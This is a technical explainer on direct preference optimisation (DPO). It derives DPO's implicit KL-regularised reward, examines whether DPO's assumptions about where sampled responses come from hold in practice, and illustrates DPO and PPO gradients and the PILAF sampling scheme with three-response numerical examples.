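# Direct preference optimisation and its implicit KL-regularised reward: do its sampling assumptions hold in practice?

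## Background: learning from preferences under a KL penalty

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both methods start from a model that can already follow instructions and try to improve its responses, as judged by people, without moving the model far from its starting point. In RLHF as usually practised, the model generates new responses throughout training and a second model scores each one. DPO instead trains on a fixed set of comparisons and generates no responses during training.

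Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classes both methods as preference fine-tuning, one of three kinds of training that now follow a language model's pretraining. The others are instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

### Policies, pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

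A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt x, written π(y | x). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats the language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. This problem is simpler than most in reinforcement learning. As Lambert explains, the response does not determine the next prompt and a single reward covers the entire response, so an episode has only one step.

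Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. A frozen copy of the resulting model normally serves as the reference policy, π_ref, and later training penalises the policy for departing from it.

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Researchers ask for comparisons because people find them easier than scores. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that their labellers could not give consistent fine-grained scores. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Comparisons are also noisy, and two labellers in that study agreed on about 73% of them.

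To get from noisy choices to a reward, both RLHF and DPO usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It is the assumption that every response has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With equal rewards, each response wins half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward. This does not matter for RLHF because the shift also leaves the best policy under its objective unchanged.

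### The objective and its penalty

That objective needs a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is such a measure, but it is not symmetric. The reverse KL averages over responses from the policy, and the forward KL averages over responses from the reference:

$$\text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

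$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Both are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives A 0.99 and B 0.01 has a reverse KL of 0.64 and a forward KL of 1.61, using natural logarithms. If the policy never produces B, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while the forward KL becomes infinite. If instead the reference gives A 0.99 and B 0.01 and the policy gives each 0.5, the reverse KL is 1.61. So a reverse KL penalty penalises a policy mildly for abandoning some of the reference's responses and much more for taking up responses the reference hardly ever gives.

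RLHF uses the reverse direction. Its KL-regularised objective, J, is the expected reward of the policy's responses minus β times the reverse KL, averaged over prompts from a dataset D:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference to increase reward. The reward and KL terms are both averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into a single average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. The subtracted term penalises responses that have become more likely than they were under the reference.

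The penalty is used partly because the reward is an estimate. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time. A policy optimised heavily against such a model can produce responses that score well but read badly, particularly if they are unlike anything the labellers compared. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, say the KL term is meant to prevent this and to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. In some tasks the penalty also covers part of the goal that the reward leaves out. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to continue a story in a positive tone, asked their labellers only about the tone, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

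The KL penalty would matter even if the reward were perfect, because without it the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response to each prompt. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives a Bayesian interpretation, with the reference policy as the prior, the reward as evidence, and the optimum of J as the posterior. On this interpretation, β is part of the definition of the target distribution.

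Some evidence suggests that the penalty has less effect in practice than these arguments imply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) scored policies with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. Varying the penalty changed how early the gold score levelled off, but not the score a policy reached at a given KL distance, so its effect resembled early stopping. This result may be sensitive to other training settings, according to the paper. A given β also doesn't guarantee a given KL distance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different KL values. J has a definite optimum, but a finite training run may not reach it, whichever algorithm it uses.

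Computing J exactly is out of the question. The story continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments were only 24 tokens long, yet a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than 10^112 of them. The direct way to estimate the reverse KL is to sample responses from the policy, compute the log ratio for each and take the mean. After an update the policy is a different distribution, and a direct estimate needs new samples. (Reweighting old samples is possible in principle, at a cost in accuracy that grows as the two distributions separate.)

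A forward KL is easier to handle because it is an average over a fixed distribution. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, show that minimising the forward KL from a data distribution to the model is equivalent to maximum-likelihood training. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning can therefore use a fixed dataset without sampling from the model. For J, they derive a gradient that is again an average over the policy's own responses, each weighted by its reward minus the KL penalty.

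### The PPO pipeline and the part DPO replaces

The standard way to optimise J is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO when they built InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three stages.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Labellers wrote example responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts.
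2. Reward modelling. Labellers ranked sampled responses to about 33,000 prompts. The team fitted a network that outputs one number per response, choosing its parameters to make the observed preferences as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.
3. Reinforcement learning. For each of about 31,000 further prompts the current policy generated a response, the reward model scored it, and the system subtracted a KL penalty token by token. PPO then adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the cycle began again with the updated policy.

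Labellers preferred the largest resulting model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

The third stage uses far more responses than people see. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train a useful reward model, and the policy then generated two million responses for that model to score. This stage also needs a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues count four networks in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model, which predicts reward and steadies the updates.

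DPO keeps the first stage and replaces the other two with a single classification loss on the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues derive this loss by writing the reward as β times the log of the ratio between policy and reference probability. Fitting the pairs and improving the policy then become one step, and training needs only the policy, the reference and the dataset of pairs.

The outline of the method in the original DPO paper assumes that the responses in the preference dataset came from π_ref. In general they come from some sampling distribution μ, which may be neither the reference nor the policy being trained. The paper allows for this, since people often want to reuse public datasets. When the model that produced the responses is unavailable, the paper recommends fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using that as the reference, to reduce the mismatch.

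### On-policy is not the same as online

Discussions of DPO and PPO often conflate two properties of training data. Data are on-policy if the responses come from the policy being updated, and off-policy if they come from anywhere else. Training is offline if it uses a dataset fixed in advance, and online if it collects new responses and labels along the way. *BPO* (2024), a paper on staying close to the model that generates the data, states that online learning is not equivalent to on-policy learning. The two properties can combine in all four ways, but offline training can be on-policy only until the first update changes the policy.

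DPO is usually offline and off-policy. A team downloads a public set of comparisons between other models' responses and trains on it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes standard DPO data this way and identifies distribution shift as the risk.

Offline training can also begin on-policy. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained a research agent by having its supervised fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, pairing the two best attempts with the two worst, and running DPO on the roughly 21,000 resulting pairs, with the same fine-tuned model as the reference. Strictly speaking, the pairs were on-policy only for the first update. Some researchers use the term more loosely; *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), for example, counts pairs from a recent checkpoint of the model as on-policy.

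An online, on-policy procedure draws every new response from the current policy. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes a simple version in which each round samples responses from the latest policy, obtains a preference, refits the reward and derives the next policy. The sampling distribution changes from round to round, but the KL penalty is always measured against the original reference policy. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that online preference training can only work with what the model produces. Training therefore cannot reach a good response that the policy never samples.

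Training can also be online and off-policy. Large systems often generate responses on some machines while updating the model on others, so the policy has changed by the time a response is used for training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained on responses up to 128 steps old in *Stable Asynchrony*. In *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025), the generating machines can even deliberately sample from the reference policy.

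The literature applies the labels "online" and "offline" to different parts of the process. Stiennon and colleagues call their setting offline because they sent comparisons to labellers in large batches, but their PPO stage still generated new responses continually. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) finds no agreed definition and reports that some researchers class RLHF with a frozen reward model as offline. The survey treats the reward model's scores as feedback and so counts RLHF as online, which is the more useful convention for comparing PPO with DPO.

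The value of collecting new human labels during training seems to depend on the task. Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model fitted once, to responses from the original model, with one they kept refitting to new human comparisons of the policy's latest responses. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with the refitted reward model 71% of the time. For the style tasks, the two policies did about equally well.

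PPO with a frozen reward model receives no new human labels during training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) stress that the reward model is trained on the same preference pairs that an offline method would use directly, so they do not assume that online training is better. However, PPO does get reward-model scores for millions of responses sampled from the current policy, and J is an average over exactly those responses. DPO has only its pairs, and the probability it ends up giving to a response outside them depends on how the network generalises. In theory the two methods have the same target, so when is a fixed set of pairs enough to reach it?

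## How DPO turns a policy into an implicit reward

The DPO loss comes from a formula for the policy that maximises J under a given reward. The formula can also be solved for the reward, which gives a reward under which a given policy maximises J. Rafailov and colleagues substitute this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry model, which leaves a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference.

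### From reward to policy and back

Fix a prompt x, a reward r and a positive β. Multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \exp(r(x,y')/\beta)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

The total, Z(x), is known as the partition function. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π*:

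$$r(x,y) = \beta\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

To see that π* maximises J, substitute this expression for r into J at the prompt x. The log π_ref terms cancel, leaving

$$J_x(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only maximiser. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by β times its reverse KL from π*.

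The optimum is therefore a reweighted copy of the reference. Two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference, and a reward advantage of β multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. The theorem in Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, requires the reference to give some probability to every response that a candidate policy could produce. Neural language models usually meet this support condition because they give nearly every token a non-zero probability. But Zhao points out that the probability of a whole response can still be extremely small.

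Computing π* directly is impractical because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Comparisons avoid the problem. For two responses to the same prompt, the term β log Z(x) is the same, so it disappears from the difference in reward. The Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

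The last step is to replace the unknown π* with a trainable policy π_θ, where θ stands for the network's parameters, and choose θ to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

It is the usual loss for training a reward model, except that the score of a response is now

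$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This score is the implicit reward. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses, and Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of the loss for that case.

The expression inside σ is the difference between the two scores, which contains four log probabilities. Rearranging them shows that the expression equals β times the amount by which training has raised the log odds of y_w over y_l, relative to the reference. If training starts from the reference, this amount is initially zero for every pair, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, even for pairs where the reference already strongly favours the preferred response.

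Every policy is also the exact optimum of J for its own implicit reward. Putting r̂_θ into the formula for the optimum makes the partition function equal to 1 and returns π_θ. At the start of training, the implicit reward is zero for every response, so the reference is the best policy. A wrong DPO policy therefore always means a wrong implicit reward, whereas PPO can have a good reward model and still fail to find the best policy for it.

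### Which reward the comparisons identify

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Comparisons do not distinguish between equivalent rewards, but any of them gives the same optimal policy π*, because the factor exp(f(x)/β) cancels between the numerator of π* and the partition function.

Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that writing the reward as a log ratio does not restrict the preferences that DPO can represent, provided that β is positive, the reference gives every response a positive probability and the policy can be any distribution. Under those conditions, every equivalence class of rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref). The proof takes any reward in the class and subtracts β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. By the formula for r above, the remainder is β log(π*/π_ref).

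Each class contains exactly one such reward. If the implicit rewards of two policies π and π′ differed by f(x), then π′(y | x) would equal π(y | x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response y. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be zero. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) uses a similar argument. At the global optimum of a pairwise loss, a free-standing reward model recovers the log probability of the target distribution only up to a constant, but normalisation removes that constant if the model is itself a probability distribution.

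Implicit rewards cannot be compared across prompts, because the missing constant is unknown and depends on the prompt. If a response to one prompt scores 2 and a response to another scores 1, this does not show that people would value the first more highly.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 1. The partition function is the sum of the third row below, about 2.79, and its logarithm is about 1.03.

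| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.48 |
| Optimal probability | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Implicit reward at the optimum | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |

Each implicit reward equals the true reward minus 1.03, so the differences between responses' implicit rewards equal the differences between their true rewards. The sign of an implicit reward shows only whether the policy makes that response more or less likely than the reference does. B's implicit reward is slightly negative, even though B beats A in 73% of comparisons, because C gains so much probability that B loses a little.

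The optimal policy has a J of 1.03, compared with 0.70 for the reference policy. A policy that always gives C, the best response, gets the maximum reward of 2, but subtracting its KL penalty of 1.61 leaves a J of 0.39, which is worse than leaving the reference policy unchanged.

Preference frequencies and the reference policy are enough to recover the optimal policy. Suppose labellers prefer B to A 73.1% of the time, and C to B equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each frequency corresponds to a reward gap of 1. Multiplying the reference odds by e raises the odds of B to A from 0.6 to 1.63, and of C to B from 0.67 to 1.81. Only one set of three probabilities has those odds and sums to 1, and it is the optimal policy in the table. Labellers don't need to compare A with C, because the model implies that they would prefer C 88% of the time.

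### Five premises

The claim that minimising the DPO loss maximises J therefore depends on certain premises. If J uses the true reward behind the labellers' choices, there are five.

1. The Bradley–Terry model holds. This premise guarantees that there is a reward for J to refer to, and lets DPO convert preference frequencies into reward gaps. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that under this model J and the DPO loss, averaged over the whole population of pairs and labels, have the same optimal policy.

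2. The policy class contains the optimum. The derivation chooses among all probability distributions over responses, whereas training chooses among those the network can represent. This premise, realisability, ensures that π* is available. Without it, J and the DPO loss can favour different approximations to π*.

3. The sampled pairs cover the relevant responses. If the labellers in the example had compared only A and B, the data would fix the odds of B to A at 1.63 and leave C free to have any probability below 1. Coverage supplies the missing ratios.

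4. There are enough comparisons. The derivation uses preference probabilities, but a dataset records individual choices. With more data the average loss approaches its population value. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, take the error in estimated preferences to shrink in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons, so halving it takes four times as much data.

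5. Optimisation reaches the minimum. For a policy with one adjustable number per response, the DPO loss is convex, so a suitable gradient method can find its lowest value. A neural network's parameters offer no such guarantee.

The narrower claim that DPO and RLHF produce the same policy from the same dataset, whether or not that policy is a good one, needs fewer of these premises. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves this claim if the reward model and the implicit reward can represent the same functions, the policy class contains the best policy, and both methods optimise exactly. Neither coverage nor the number of comparisons matters, because both methods fit the same reward to the same data and so make the same errors.

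This result rules out one simple explanation for any advantage of PPO, that sampling from the policy adds information about human preferences beyond what the pairs contain. The result has limited practical use, though, because many policies fit equally well when the data leave C's probability undetermined. DPO and PPO then share a set of optima, but their runs may end at different ones.

Yang and colleagues argue that the equivalence also requires π* to give each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails in the example if β is 5, because the optimal policy is then about (0.43, 0.31, 0.26) and A remains more likely than B even though labellers usually prefer B. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise fundamentally different objectives in such cases.

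Their equations do not support that conclusion. Substituting π* into the Bradley–Terry model gives an identity that holds whichever response π* favours. With β at 5, the population DPO loss also reaches its minimum at (0.43, 0.31, 0.26). Raising the odds of B further would increase the loss, because the implicit reward would then predict that B wins more than 73% of the time. A is still more probable than B because of the KL penalty, which both methods share, and the paper accepts that RLHF also favours the rejected response here. The equivalence does not depend on the condition, but the condition is useful for judging whether J, with a given reference and β, is a sensible objective. It also explains how the DPO loss can fall while the policy still ranks a pair the wrong way round.

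### Why the ideal optimum does not depend on μ

None of the five premises says that the pairs must come from the policy or from the reference. Suppose each pair consists of two independent draws from a sampling distribution μ. Let p* be the true probability that labellers prefer y to y′, and let q_π be the probability predicted by the policy's implicit reward. The population loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y,y'\sim\mu}\big[\,p^*\log q_\pi + (1-p^*)\log(1-q_\pi)\,\big]$$

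For any one pair, the loss is smallest when q_π equals p*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, π* achieves this for every pair, so it minimises every term in the average. Changing μ changes only the weights on those terms, so π* remains a minimiser.

It is also the only minimiser if μ gives every response a positive probability. Any minimiser must match all the pairwise preferences, which fixes the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, these ratios determine the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem of this kind for IPO, their alternative to DPO with a squared loss, assuming that μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses. The argument also applies to DPO because the logistic loss, like the squared loss, is strictly convex in the difference between two scores.

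The same paper gives another explanation of why μ drops out. It defines a general objective that compares each response from the policy with one drawn from μ, and scores the policy's response by an increasing function of the probability that it is preferred. If that function is the log odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the expected score of a response y is r(y) minus the average reward under μ. That average is the same for every response, so it does not affect the optimal policy. If the score is the preference probability itself, as in IPO, the optimal policy does depend on μ. Independence from μ therefore depends on combining log odds with the Bradley–Terry model, and other preference losses may not have it.

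Even in the ideal case, μ can affect how quickly training reaches the optimum. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, studied policies with one parameter per response, rewards between 0 and 1 and exact gradients. They measured the error as the difference between the true reward gap and the implicit reward gap for any two responses. When pairs are sampled uniformly from all responses, this error is at most 0.588^T after T updates, so it is below 0.005 after ten updates.

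Shi and colleagues also propose samplers that mix uniform pairs with pairs more likely to contain one high-reward and one low-reward response. With these samplers, training converges quadratically, so each update roughly squares the error close to the optimum. One version needs the true reward and is only theoretical. The other uses the current policy's implicit reward instead, so its sampling distribution changes during training. All of these samplers lead to the same π*.

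The proof of independence uses all of the first four premises, so μ matters again if any of them fails. If the network cannot represent π*, or if no reward explains all the preferences, the policy cannot fit every pair, and μ's weights determine which pairs it fits best. A response with zero weight under μ drops out of the loss. With limited data, a small weight means few comparisons. In the example, 44% of pairs compare C with another response when μ is uniform. If μ gives A and B 0.495 each and C 0.01, that share falls to 2%. The population optimum is the same, but in a dataset of 1,000 pairs only about 20 comparisons help to estimate C's reward relative to A and B, instead of about 444.

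### Why the paper samples from the reference

If the ideal optimum does not depend on μ, the DPO paper's instruction to sample both responses from π_ref needs a practical justification. The paper mentions distribution shift but does not develop the argument. One reason is that π* reweights π_ref, so any response π* can produce can also be sampled from π_ref. Sampling from π_ref therefore meets the coverage premise in principle, though a finite sample may miss rare responses. Training also usually starts from π_ref, so the first updates use responses typical of the current policy.

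Rafailov and colleagues could follow this procedure in only one of their three tasks. For film reviews, they used their own fine-tuned model to sample four completions for each of 25,000 openings, then formed six pairs from each set of four. For summaries of Reddit posts, they reused human comparisons of samples from a different, though similarly trained, model. For dialogue, they used a public dataset of 170,000 conversations whose responses came from an unknown language model.

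For the dialogue task, they therefore used their workaround of creating a reference model by fine-tuning a pretrained model on only the preferred responses. This brings the reference model closer to the dataset but does not recover the model that generated the responses, because the preferred responses are a selected sample of its output.

In the three-response example, this selection changes the target of training. Suppose the pairs are independent draws from the original reference, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The preferred responses then follow a distribution of about (0.35, 0.34, 0.30), which already gives C more probability than the reference does. If fine-tuning reproduces that distribution exactly and DPO then runs with β = 1, the optimum is about (0.10, 0.26, 0.64), compared with (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) under the original reference. The difference arises because the preferences are used twice, once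 to build the new reference and once in the loss. DPO still maximises a KL-regularised objective, but the penalty now measures distance from the fine-tuned model instead of the original reference.

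## What the DPO gradient estimates and which samples it needs

A random batch of preference pairs gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the DPO loss, whatever distribution μ the responses were sampled from, because μ is part of the definition of the loss. Whether a step along that gradient increases J, however, depends on μ. The ideal optimum is the same for every μ that covers all the responses, but the optimisation path to it varies with μ.

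### Both gradients in pair form

For one labelled pair, the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(·) is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the opposite preference, so a pair has little effect if the implicit reward already gives its label a high probability.

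To see what this estimates, average over the labels. Take two responses y₁ and y₂ from μ, and write Δr* for the difference between their true rewards and Δr̂ for the difference between their implicit rewards. Labellers prefer y₁ with probability σ(Δr*), and the update then pushes towards y₁ with weight 1 − σ(Δr̂). Otherwise they prefer y₂, and the update pushes the other way with weight σ(Δr̂). The average push towards y₁ is therefore σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr̂), which gives

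$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x;\,y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

So DPO corrects errors in predicted preference frequencies, and its average push on a pair is zero once the predicted frequency is right. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without the weighting factor, which caused the model to degenerate. The same averaging suggests why, since without the factor the average push is 2σ(Δr*) − 1, which does not depend on the policy and so does not shrink as the policy improves.

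The gradient of J takes one more step. Differentiating J gives the average of (r* − r̂)∇log π over the policy's own responses. (Differentiating the log π inside the KL term adds nothing, because ∇log π averages to zero under π.) For the same reason this average is a covariance, and a covariance equals half the average product of differences between two independent draws:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x;\,y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\Delta r^*-\Delta\hat r\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

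*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) proves both formulas and builds a sampling method on the comparison. Apart from constants, the gradients differ in two ways. DPO averages over pairs from μ, while J averages over pairs from the current policy π, and DPO first passes the reward differences through the logistic function. That function has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so if the pairs come from π and the reward differences are small, the DPO direction is close to β/2 times ∇J. For large differences the logistic curve flattens, and the error in a preference frequency can never exceed 1, however large the underlying error in reward.

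If training goes over a fixed dataset several times, each batch still gives an unbiased gradient for the average loss on that dataset, but no longer for the population loss, because the policy has already adapted to those labels. In on-policy DPO, μ changes with every update, but Shi and colleagues state that the gradient treats the sampling probabilities as constants. Differentiating through them would add a term that favours pairs with a low loss, so the policy could reduce its loss by producing pairs whose labels are easy to predict.

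### The three directions in the earlier example

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the policy still equals the reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at the first update, and the average reward is 0.7. Suppose the policy has one adjustable logit per response, so that its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The component of ∇J for each logit is then the response's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average), so C's component is 0.2 × (2 − 0.7) = 0.26.

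| Ascent direction | A | B | C | Angle to ∇J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient of J | −0.350 | 0.090 | 0.260 | 0° |
| DPO, pairs from the policy | −0.145 | 0.042 | 0.104 | 2° |
| DPO, pairs from μ = (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) | −0.047 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 28° |

With on-policy pairs, the DPO direction is almost parallel to the gradient of J. With the skewed μ, it raises the second-best response, B, more than the best one, C. The labels are equally accurate in both cases, but under this μ, A is paired with B in 14.4% of pairs and with C in only 3.6%. B therefore gets more than three times as many wins over A as C does, even though C wins a larger share of its comparisons. The gradient is also small because 82% of the pairs contain the same response twice and contribute nothing.

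This does little harm here, because a small step in the skewed direction raises J 88% as much as a step of the same length in the steepest direction. As the odds of B to A approach their correct value, those pairs contribute less to the gradient. The remaining error concerns C, so later updates shift towards correcting it. If the five premises of the derivation hold, DPO with either sampling distribution and ascent on J all end at (0.18, 0.29, 0.53).

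A DPO step can also lower J, even with correct preferences and exact gradients. If the rewards are still 0, 1 and 2 but the reference is (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), a batch that compares only A and B raises B's logit and lowers A's by the same amount. B's reward is higher than A's but below the average, which is now 1.3, and most of the probability that B gains comes from C. If each logit moves by 0.1, the expected reward falls from 1.300 to 1.297, and the KL penalty lowers J a little further. J still falls at first if C makes up 0.2% of the draws from μ, even though μ then covers every response and the optimum of the loss is π*.

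On-policy sampling doesn't remove the effect of the logistic function either. If C's reward in the original example were 10 instead of 2, the angle between the on-policy DPO direction and ∇J would grow from 2° to 17°. Following ∇J would lower B's logit because B would be worse than average, but DPO would still raise it slightly.

The angles would differ in a neural network, where updating on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses outside it. The pair formulas still hold there, but they don't give the size of that effect.

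### PILAF: choosing pairs to match the gradient of J

Feng and colleagues use the two formulas to decide which pairs to send to labellers during training. Their exact scheme, T-PILAF, needs two tilted versions of the current policy:

$$\pi^+\propto\pi_\theta\,e^{\hat r_\theta}=\pi_\theta\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta},\qquad \pi^-\propto\pi_\theta\,e^{-\hat r_\theta}=\pi_\theta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\right)^{\beta}$$

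The tilted policy π⁺ exaggerates the changes that training has made so far, and π⁻ partly undoes them. For each prompt, T-PILAF draws either both responses from π or one each from π⁺ and π⁻. It chooses the tilted pair with probability Z⁺Z⁻/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻), where Z⁺ and Z⁻ are the normalising constants of π⁺ and π⁻.

This mixture cancels the slope of the logistic function. Compared with two independent draws from π, it produces a given pair more often by a factor proportional to

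$$2+e^{\Delta\hat r}+e^{-\Delta\hat r}=\frac{1}{\sigma'(\Delta\hat r)}$$

where σ′ is the slope. For small errors, σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr̂) is approximately σ′(Δr̂)(Δr* − Δr̂). DPO therefore reacts weakly to reward errors on pairs where the implicit reward predicts a lopsided result, since the slope is small there. T-PILAF makes up for this by sampling those pairs more often. The slope and its reciprocal multiply to 1, which leaves the pair form of ∇J.

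With a suitable weight on each prompt, the theorem is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\frac{\beta}{\bar Z}\,\nabla_\theta J+T_2$$

where Z̄ is the average of 1 + Z⁺Z⁻ over prompts. The error term T₂ is at most a constant times the average of (Δr* − Δr̂)² over on-policy pairs, so it shrinks quickly as the implicit reward improves. The constant, however, contains the factor 1 + e^(2R), where R bounds the absolute size of both rewards. At R = 5 that factor is about 22,000, so the bound guarantees little until the policy is close to the optimum.

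At the start of training the implicit reward is zero, so both tilted policies equal π and T-PILAF reduces to ordinary on-policy sampling. The on-policy row in the table therefore also applies to T-PILAF. In that case the theorem's main term is half of ∇J, and T₂ is about 18% as long.

The tilts do matter if, for example, training has overshot and the policy is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). With β = 1, π⁻ is then the reference itself and π⁺ is roughly (0.01, 0.97, 0.02). T-PILAF draws a tilted pair 69% of the time, and its DPO direction is 4° from ∇J, compared with 7° for ordinary on-policy pairs. The tilts therefore reduce the error, but it was already small with on-policy sampling in this example.

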